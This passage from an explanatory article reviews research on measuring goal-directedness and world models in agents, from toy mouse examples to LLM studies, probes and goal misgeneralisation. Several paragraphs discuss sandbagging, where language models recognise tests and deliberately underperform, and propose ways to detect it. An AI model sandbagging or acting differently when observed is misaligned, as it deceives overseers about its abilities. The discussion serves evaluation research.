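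The assumption may matter less in practice than it seems. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of goals. In their experiments, every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the researchers could still recover a good model as long as the agent did well on average. Lu and colleagues propose checking one piece of the world at a time. For a piece the agent has mastered, the error shrinks like 1/n, faster than the earlier 1/√n. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so a tester can use it to confirm that an agent knows how slippery the ice is only if the tester already knows.

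Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with the average, and allows agents that choose partly at random or can't see everything. (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in similar directions.) Nayebi's starting point is a formula for a choice between two actions. If an agent takes the worse one with probability w, the share of its possible success that it loses is

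w × (difference between the two chances of success) / (larger chance of success)

In the mouse's original world, where the chances are 0.70 and 0.30, a mouse that goes the wrong way one time in ten loses 5.7% of the cheese it could have had. If the chances were 0.51 and 0.49, it could go the wrong way every time and lose only 4%. Good results show that a system can make the distinctions that matter for the tasks it has faced, but not whether it can make distinctions that never mattered for those tasks.

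Even perfect results can't reveal everything the mouse believes. Suppose it goes right and slips, and we want to know whether it believes it would also have slipped on the left. In one possible world, the ice is bad in a quarter of rounds, and in those rounds the mouse slips whichever way it goes. In another, each side is slippery in a quarter of rounds, independently of the other. The mouse slips equally often in both worlds and should act the same way, so its behaviour can't reveal which world it believes it is in. Nayebi proves that the same limit applies in general to questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

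A tester can try only a few changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt calculate how far past behaviour constrains what a competent agent will do after an untested change. They derive upper and lower bounds on how much better one action would seem to the agent than another. Sometimes these bounds rule out an action, but often several actions remain possible.

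### Can a table contain a world model?

The theorems apply to a look-up table as much as to a brain, because their proofs use only the agent's choices. If the toy mouse's table has "go right" for every lever probability up to 0.75 and "pull the lever" for every one above it, then the table contains the value of p, even if the number appears nowhere in it. Similarly, a printed tide table contains information about the moon's orbit without computing anything. The theorems do rule out a system that handles all these changes without having the information in any form.

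Whether to call this a world model depends partly on how the term is used. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses from learned simulators to video generators. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* argues that the term is misleading here, because a world model ordinarily means a part of a mind that the mind uses to think, and the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a model by asking enough questions. The outsider also chooses the variables, so questioning the same doctor about salt intake and blood pressure could produce a different model than asking about diet and life expectancy.

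Richens and colleagues accept most of this. They say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* defines agency more strictly than Kenton and colleagues do. In addition to adaptation, it separately requires an outcome model, which is the ability to represent how actions relate to outcomes. If information in any form is enough, a system that adapts well to enough changes automatically meets this condition, but if the system has to consult the model, the table doesn't meet it.

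To find out whether a system uses its model, we have to change something inside it. Suppose a mouse stores its estimate of p in one place and calculates its choices from it. Changing this estimate from 0.75 to 0.60 would make the mouse start pulling the lever at 0.65 and 0.70, and its choices in dozens of other situations would shift to match. In the table, changing one entry changes only one choice. Richens and Everitt describe such an experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers altered the internal representation of the board that the network had developed, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training.

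## When behaviour changes little or not at all

If a mouse knows that the cheese has moved and still goes right, the cause may be a stiff leg rather than a goal. But a mouse with a goal may also fail to respond. The change may have been too small to matter, or the mouse may be indifferent between the options, lack the skill to respond, want something other than cheese, or behave differently because someone is testing it. A tester can check each explanation.

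### Why a system with a goal may not respond

The old action may still be best after a change, as when the cheese moves but is on the right in 60% of rounds. The change has to be big enough to make another action better.

Sometimes the mouse responds too weakly for the tester to notice. Suppose it used to go right in 90% of rounds and now does so in 70%. With 20 rounds before the change and 20 after, a standard significance test would miss this drop more than half the time. With 100 rounds before and 100 after, the test would detect it more than nine times in ten.

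A mouse has no reason to switch sides if it likes the bread on one side as much as the cheese on the other. The tester can add a crumb on the left, which should attract a mouse with no preference but won't affect one with a stiff leg. If the mouse has just eaten and doesn't want food, the crumb won't help, and the tester has to wait until the mouse is hungry.

Most of Hershberger's chicks presumably wanted the food but couldn't make themselves walk away from it. To find out whether a mouse on reversed ice has the same problem, the tester could test that skill by itself on firm ground, by putting one piece of cheese behind glass so that the mouse has to walk away from it to reach another. If the mouse never manages this, its failure on the ice probably has more to do with its abilities than with what it wants.

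The mouse may also have another goal. Perhaps the right-hand square is warmer. If the tester heats the left-hand square instead and the mouse moves there, it was probably seeking warmth. Nobody can test for every possible goal, so failing to find another goal is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

A goal may change during the test. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They warn that it can be gradual and cause only subtle changes in behaviour. It is therefore worth repeating the original task at the end of a long test.

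Finally, a mouse may freeze when a person leans over its cage, and a hidden camera would show what it does when nobody is there. Language models are harder to observe unnoticed because they may recognise a test from its wording. Safety researchers call it sandbagging if a model then underperforms on purpose. The tester can make the same change in two versions of a task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the model behaves differently in the two, the appearance of a test affects its behaviour. Matching behaviour is inconclusive, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

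As with ignorance, anyone who offers one of these explanations should say what would make the system respond.

### Measuring adaptation by degrees

In many of these cases the system responds a little, which makes a yes-or-no test awkward. MacDermott and colleagues suggest three ways to grade adaptation besides speed. Effectiveness is how well the system does after a change, compared with how well it could have done or how well it did before. Robustness is the range of changes to its surroundings that it can handle, and retargetability is the same for changes to its goal.

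We can calculate effectiveness for the mouse. Once the cheese is on the left in 90% of rounds, the best policy gets it in 70%. A mouse that goes left two times in three gets it in about 57% of rounds, so its regret (the shortfall from the best policy) is about 13 percentage points. A stiff-legged mouse gets the cheese in 30% of rounds, so its regret is 40 points. Grading this way gives credit for a partial response, but the tester still has to make a change.

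In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which doesn't require a change in behaviour. It quantifies Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random.

### Deriving the score for a mouse

Their example is again the mouse that can see the cheese. The cheese is on each side equally often. Suppose the mouse approaches it 80% of the time. The floor is firm, so the mouse gets the cheese whenever it approaches. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

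We first have to turn "it wants cheese" into a prediction. If we predicted that the mouse would always approach, a single wrong turn would refute us. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of success. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it (the one with the highest entropy). This policy assumes nothing about the mouse except how good it is at getting cheese. For a single choice, such policies have the form

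P(approach) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it chooses at random. As β grows it approaches more and more often, and when β is negative it tends to avoid the cheese.

Next, we choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does. To get a probability of 0.8, we need e^(2β) = 4, so β is ln 2. We measure the quality of the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual choices:

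0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing at random gives each choice a probability of one half, so its average log probability is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

If the mouse always approaches, we can make β as large as we like, and the prediction becomes certain. The average logarithm is then ln 1 = 0, and the score is 0.69, which is the most a choice between two options can give. More generally, a mouse that approaches with probability a has a score of

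MEG = ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

This formula gives the same result for a and 1 − a, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, with β at minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and no mouse avoids the cheese every time by accident. For readers who find this odd, they suggest in a footnote a signed version that gives a negative score to a mouse that does worse than random. The arrows in a mechanised causal graph also don't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

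Choosing β afresh for each mouse also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the rewards. If we fixed β at 1, the average logarithm for a mouse that always approaches would be −0.13 with rewards of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with rewards of +2 and −2. The mouse would seem more goal-directed just because we had written down bigger numbers. With MEG, doubling the rewards halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged.

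A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. If a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, every policy does equally well. The mouse is then compared only with the most random policy, which predicts its behaviour no better than guessing.

The score adds up over choices, so a high score may mean only that the task was long. Ten separate choices between left and right could give as much as 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer task gives more chances to gather it.

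### How a habit can score as high as a goal

Now consider a mouse that always goes right. If the cheese is equally often on either side, this mouse approaches it in half the rounds and walks away in the other half. Let s be the probability of approaching in our prediction. The average logarithm is

0.5 ln s + 0.5 ln(1 − s)

which is highest when s is a half, where it equals −0.69. This is no better than guessing, so the mouse scores 0.

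If the cheese is always on the right, the same mouse approaches it every time. We can then set s to 1, which makes the average logarithm 0 and the mouse's score 0.69. The mouse behaves exactly as it did before, but its score rises from the minimum to the maximum because of where the cheese is. If the cheese were on the right in 90% of rounds, the mouse would score 0.37, nearly twice the score of the mouse that approached visible cheese 80% of the time.

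An agent acting on a habit that always succeeds makes the same choices as one pursuing a goal, so any measure based only on those choices must give both the same score. The table uses the signed version of MEG to score the three mice from the earlier discussion of choosing what to change. All three can see the cheese and have had time to learn.

| Mouse | Cheese always on the right | Cheese equally often on either side | Either side, with directions reversed |
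|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks towards any cheese it sees | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Chooses by expected result | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first column, all three look like perfect cheese-seekers. Only the last column, with both changes, separates all of them. Without the sign, the mouse that walks towards the cheese would also score 0.69 there, because it fails so reliably.

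MacDermott and colleagues call this the primary drawback of MEG. They suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might fix the problem, but leave that to later work. They also point out that two almost identical systems can get very different scores. If the systems differ only in their first move, they may spend the rest of the time in different places and face different choices.

A habit can also get a high score if we choose the wrong outcome to measure. The mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the right-hand square. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model for the text it writes would tell us little.

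Choosing an outcome further away doesn't always help us find the real goal. If a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is provably at least as high. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps us detect long-term goals early, but in such cases we can't use the score to separate means from ends, as we can by cutting the link between the mouse's square and the cheese.

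### Results from CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards 30% of the time. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square and loses 1 for entering any other square.

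They calculated two scores for each policy. The first used the game's real reward as the goal. For the second, they used a small neural network to search for the reward over the squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour, as a tester who didn't know the goal would have to do.

In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy except for a fixed proportion of random moves. Its score for the real reward was 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.20 with 50% and 0.008 with 90%. The scores for the best-fitting reward were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09. As one would hope, an agent that mostly acts at random seems to have no goal.

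The drop from perfect play is surprisingly steep, though, since an agent that made no random moves scored 37.8 for the real reward in the other experiment. This is probably because one value of β has to fit every move. A reliable goal-seeker would almost never step towards the cliff, so a single random step that way lowers the best β, which then predicts the agent's many good moves less well. On this measure, a competent but occasionally careless system may look barely goal-directed.

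The other experiment made the task easier by stretching the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent always played perfectly.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real reward | Score for the best-fitting reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward mostly falls as the goal gets bigger, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. The score for the best-fitting reward stays high. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it behaved as if only those squares were its goal. A goal narrower than the real one therefore predicted its behaviour better.

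In the first row, the search scored 3.5 below the real reward. It should have scored at least as high, provided the network could represent that reward. The search can get stuck, so it guarantees only a lower bound, and a tester who gets a low score may have missed the goal.

### Separating lack of skill from lack of effort

MEG gives a clumsy mouse that is trying hard the same score as a skilful one that can't be bothered, if both get the cheese equally often. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to tell such cases apart. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has for a given goal, and calculate it as

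(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does as well as its skills allow scores 1, even if those skills are poor.

Most of their tasks involve stacking imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions mention that averaging several readings gives a better estimate.

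With four blocks, two picked at random make a tower 15 centimetres tall on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to reach 16.8 but builds towers of 16.2. Its goal-directedness is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67.

To find out what the model could have done, Everitt and colleagues asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the larger task 10,000 times. In each run, they added similar errors to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and calculated the height of the tower. If the model measures as carefully in the larger task as it does when measuring is the whole task, its real towers should match the simulated ones in height.

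Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which mostly takes thought. The separate tests for this task checked how many arrangements the model could come up with, how accurately it could work out their heights and whether it could pick the best one. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. A fourth task combined all of these with measuring.

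Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Its towers were uneven as a result.

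In these results, the more skilled models were not always the more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in the same task but scored very high, because they did about as well as expected from their separate skills.

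A long conversation might also make a model perform worse without any loss of effort. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length wasn't the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, the model still performed well below what its skills allowed.

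The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and mostly similarly in a task where a tower kept falling down and the model could give up or rebuild it. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. But the method assumes that a small task demands less effort than a large one. If a model found the larger task more interesting, its score could exceed 1. The method also assumes that the model can see how the parts fit together, and in some tasks Everitt and colleagues had to hint that the first arrangement might not be the best.

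A low score also doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model with those goals has a reason to measure each block only once. Similarly, someone who stops looking for a cheaper flight after ten minutes may want to save money but want a free evening more.

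The researchers emphasise that most models fell short, but *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the study, emphasises how little room was left for improvement. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that these tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. It suggests using the measure to detect sandbagging instead, since an unexpectedly low score on a test could be a warning sign.

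This would catch only some kinds of sandbagging, because a model that consistently hides its skill looks the same as a weak model doing its best. Suppose the model with a score of 0.67 also measured carelessly when measuring was its whole task, so that the simulation predicted towers of 16.2 centimetres. Its actual towers would then match the prediction, and its score would rise to 1.

### A small language model in a maze

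Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a single model, GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail and also examined its internal representations. It is a small model whose weights OpenAI has published, and they set it to low reasoning effort. The model was given a complete text map of a grid, showing walls, its own position and a goal, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes.

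On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. In open grids all of its moves were optimal, but in the densest mazes only 67% were.

Arghal and colleagues then changed 300 grids without changing their difficulty. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. For rotation, the p-value was 0.31 for reaching the goal and 0.84 for the share of optimal moves. For exchanging the start and the goal, the values were 0.39 and 0.18.

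The model did equally well on the original and rotated grids, which suggests that it adapted. Rotating a grid also rotates the best moves, so the model had to move differently to do as well. The averages alone wouldn't prove this, because a model that always went right might also succeed equally often on both sets of grids, but such a model couldn't have solved most of the mazes.

The model could always see the goal, so these changes are more like moving visible cheese than reversing the ice. They rule out that the model follows a fixed sequence of moves, and the walls rule out that it heads straight for the goal. But the changes don't show what the model would do if "left" started to take it right.

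### The useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key.

They also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If it is pursuing only the goal, it should be indifferent between the routes, so even a weak attraction to keys could determine its choice, as a crumb could for an indifferent mouse. But an indifferent system might still take one route more often, and the results don't include how often the model took the same route without the key. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the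 key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening a door. To test whether the model values keys, a tester could tell it that picking one up ends the game, and make that true. If the model still tried to pick up the key, it would be responding to the key itself and not to what the key does.

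### What the model represents

When the model made a bad move, it may have been pursuing the goal with a faulty map. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. The probes predicted whether each square held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal.

In 11 by 11 grids, a simple linear probe classified 39% of squares correctly, and a more flexible one classified 76% correctly. The flexible probe often missed walls, but it usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, within two squares on average even in the largest grids. So the activations contained a rough map of the grid that included the most important things, the agent and the goal.

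The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is best, so some moves that are wrong in the real grid will be right on any slightly different map. Conversely, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right in the real grid, depending on its size. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to choose one square for the goal and one for the agent. When they allowed several candidates for each, the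 decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

Researchers used other probes to look for the model's plans. These probes identified its next move 42% of the time before the model had reasoned about a grid and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, they identified all of the next five moves about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the probe for the map, however, fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. The model seems to move from representing the whole grid to representing what it will do next.

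A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal was in a different place. Replacing them in one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 runs, but replacing them in all layers at once did change it. The information that determines the move is apparently spread over many layers, and it remains unclear whether the model acts on the map the probe found.

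### Testing stronger models

GPT-OSS-20B is a small model, so its attraction to keys and its blurred maps may be weak evidence about the strongest systems. Arghal and colleagues briefly tested a stronger one, GPT-5.1-Thinking, in grids where fog hid the squares the agent hadn't yet seen. Like the smaller model, it returned to areas it had already explored and walked towards dead ends it already knew about. It reasoned about its present position and hardly considered its earlier moves. The researchers suspected a lack of skill, perhaps because models had not trained on similar problems. They left these grids out of their main study because they couldn't tell whether a model lacked the skill or the goal.

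More recent work changes something partway through an agent's task. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave a range of language models, including frontier ones, many tools that could do the same task. Some groups of tools were more reliable than others, and the reliable group changed without warning during the session. This is like moving the cheese without telling the mouse. Ye compared each such session with one in which nothing changed, so that ordinary drift in the agent's habits wouldn't be mistaken for a response.

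Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Less capable models often left out the reliable tools, but frontier models kept using them alongside the other tools. A yes-or-no test would be hard to apply to the frontier models, because an agent that tries every tool has no need to switch.

The mouse can go only one way in each round, but an agent that can call several tools may lose very little by also calling an unreliable one, so the change may have been too small to matter. A tester could check this by penalising each call or allowing only one. If the agent then chose the reliable group, and switched when a different group became reliable, that would be good evidence that it had been tracking reliability all along. Ye also found that instructions about how to choose tools substantially changed what some models did, so at least part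 of their failure to adapt was not due to a lack of skill.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests whether agents that work by typing commands into a computer revise their strategy when an assumption they made about the computer stops being true. The paper cautions that its failure rates apply only to simple, curated tests, and don't establish that an agent would adapt reliably to several changes, in very long tasks or in open-ended use. It proposes further tests in which evidence against a strategy builds up gradually, to show when the agent abandons it.

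Such a test would measure how much evidence an agent needs, which a single success score can't show. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that evaluators should test the agent together with its environment, rather than the model alone, and examine its actions and strategy as well as its results. For the mouse, this would mean recording which way it sets off in every round, as well as how much cheese it has eaten by the end of the day.

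## Working out which goal the changes reveal

A mouse that ignores moved cheese may have been after something else, such as a warm square. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case in a trained network. The network learned to steer a cartoon mouse through randomly generated mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

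The network could still find its way through a maze. Safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal other than the one its training reward was meant to teach. Langosco and colleagues think it may be more dangerous than a simple breakdown, because a system that has kept its skills can do more damage.

### The moved coin

The same team used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, the network could reliably reach the coin. But when the coin was somewhere else, the character generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

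These are early results from small networks, and they depend heavily on where the reward was during training.

| Reward's place in training | Result when the reward could be anywhere |
|---|---|
| Coin always at the right-hand end | Character generally ignores the coin |
| Coin in a random place in 2% of levels | Far fewer missed coins |
| Coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level | Character collects coins throughout the level |
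| Cheese always in the upper right corner | Mouse goes to the corner |
| Cheese anywhere in a larger region around that corner | Mouse finds the cheese more often as the region grows |

The third row comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Ramana Kumar and Zachary Kenton co-wrote both that paper and *Discovering Agents*. Misgeneralization was more persistent in the maze than in CoinRun. The network kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large, even though that location had become an unreliable guide.

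As with other frozen networks, only the training process adapted. When every coin was at the right-hand end, a network that ran right got as much reward as one that sought coins, so the reward did not favour seeking coins. When a few coins were elsewhere during training, the process produced a network that went after coins.

"It runs right" could also mean that the network was seeking the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall. It went through and kept going all 114 times it got there. But the network's critic, which forecasts reward, forecast the most reward just before the wall, and about the same amount whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

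Running right may not be a goal at all. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained network with a program that picked at random between three ways of moving right. The network did only 3.63% better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid lava and monsters. Its character sometimes got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, which looks much like a stiff leg. The maze behavior is better evidence of a goal because reaching the corner takes different moves in every maze.

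In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When Langosco and colleagues offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, the network chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a game that rewarded opening chests, the network had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the on-screen pictures of keys that showed what it was carrying.

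In the 2026 study by Arghal and colleagues, a language model took detours to a useless key, which suggests that such attractions aren't limited to small game-playing networks. But the model's intended goal came from a prompt, and nobody knows exactly what its training had rewarded.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a way to prevent goal misgeneralization, using mouse mazes in which the cheese is in a random place with probability α and otherwise in the top left corner. If α is 0.02, a mouse that always goes to the corner gets the cheese in at least 98% of mazes, so its average score is high. Minimax regret training tries to make the mouse's worst shortfall from the best possible score as small as possible. This mouse's worst shortfall is as bad as it could be, so the training gives weight to the rare mazes that expose the problem, though it can't help if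 the cheese is always in the corner during training.

### What the maze network had learned

"It wants the corner" is too simple a description of at least one of these networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained with cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at the upper right. The network got the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside this region and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged.

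The mouse's choice was partly predictable. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, but a formula using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was near the corner and near the fork in the route. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursued different goals in different contexts.

A mouse that valued both the cheese and the corner, and disliked walking, might behave in much the same way. But it would care how many steps away the cheese was, while this network also seemed to respond to the straight-line distance, as if seeing the cheese nearby attracted it. The evidence for this is modest, because leaving the straight-line distance to the fork out of the formula reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the effect disappeared in a few of the other networks.

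The corner does seem to describe the goals of two of those networks well. They had trained with cheese in a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 region, and they didn't pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 region at all.

Mini and colleagues then looked inside the main network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

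Researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the activation. This didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it.

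These experiments show that the network used information about where the cheese was, which watching the mouse's moves couldn't have shown as directly. But they may have changed the network's information about the cheese's location rather than its goal, like telling a mouse that the cheese has moved. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the network's activations. The mouse then tended to ignore the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved just as it did when there was none. Adding the same difference didn't make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. These edits therefore didn't isolate a setting for how strongly the network pursues each goal, if it has one.

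### Infants and the two toys

Babies seem to separate objects from places in the same way. In a 1998 experiment, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a person who repeatedly reached for one of two toys, say a bear on the left with a ball on the right. Once the infants were used to this, Woodward swapped the toys. According to *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023), infants aged 6 and 9 months looked longer at a reach to the old place for the ball than at a reach to the new place for the bear.

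Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so these infants had apparently assumed that the person was after the bear rather than the left-hand side. Both explanations fitted equally well during the first part of the experiment, as "cheese" and "corner" did during the network's training. The infants' looking shows only what they expected, not what the person wanted.

Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that someone who picks one object over another may be avoiding the other one, and the swap doesn't rule this out. We could check by pairing each toy with a new one. A person who wants the bear should pick it over the new toy, while a person who dislikes the ball should pick the new toy over the ball. The swap also doesn't show whether she wants that particular bear, any bear or any soft toy. In *Will any doll do?*, Spaepen and Spelke (2007) ran six experiments to test how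 broadly 12-month-olds interpret the goal of a reach.

### Separating cheese, smell and corner

Suppose a mouse has always found cheese on the right-hand square, which also smelled of cheese and was in the corner of the room. We can move the cheese (now sealed to block its smell) and a scented cloth, but not the corner. The floor is firm, and the mouse can see the cheese and smell the cloth from the middle.

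If the mouse goes after exactly one of these things and never makes a mistake, we need two tests to find out which, because one test has only two possible results and there are three possible goals. We first put the cheese on the left and the cloth on the right, and then swap them. A mouse after cheese goes left and then right, one after the smell goes right and then left, and one after the corner goes right both times.

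In a maze with three arms, one test would be enough, with one of the three things in each arm. More generally, distinguishing n possible goals with m places to go takes at least log n / log m tests, rounded up. With two places, eight possible goals would need at least three tests.

However, the mouse may care about more than one thing. Let c, s and r be how much it values the cheese, the smell and the right-hand corner, and suppose these values are never negative and simply add up. In the first test it goes left if

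c > s + r

and in the second it goes left if s > c + r. A mouse with c = 10, s = 10 and r = 1 goes right both times, just like a mouse that cares only about the corner. We need a third test, with the cheese and the cloth both on the left, in which the mouse goes left if c + s > r.

| What the mouse values | Cheese left, cloth right | Cloth left, cheese right | Both left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese more than the other two together | Left | Right | Left |
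| Smell more than the other two together | Right | Left | Left |
| Corner more than the other two together | Right | Right | Right |
| None more than the other two together | Right | Right | Left |

We need at least two placements if the mouse has one goal and three if it may have several. These three are all the arrangements except the original. To find out how much more the mouse values cheese than smell, we would have to change something else, such as how far it has to walk.

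The tests can distinguish only between the goals on our list. A mouse that goes to the right-hand corner every time may like it because it is dark or because it is far from the door.

### How much one environment leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of working out a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved a basic theorem about it in 2000. If an agent behaves optimally, its action in every state must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action would. Each comparison gives an inequality, and every reward that satisfies all of them fits the behaviour.

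For the mouse on the original ice, let R and L be how much it values being on the right-hand and left-hand squares. Going right is optimal if

0.75R + 0.25L ≥ 0.25R + 0.75L

which simplifies to R ≥ L. This is all we learn from a mouse that goes right. It may value the squares at 10 and 0, or at 1,000 and 999. It may also value them equally, because a mouse with a constant reward does equally well whatever it does.

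Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a tester can remove only some of this uncertainty. No experiment can rule out a constant reward. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what an optimal agent does, so we can ignore such differences. The remaining uncertainty comes from having seen the agent in too few environments, and a tester can remove it by observing the agent in more.

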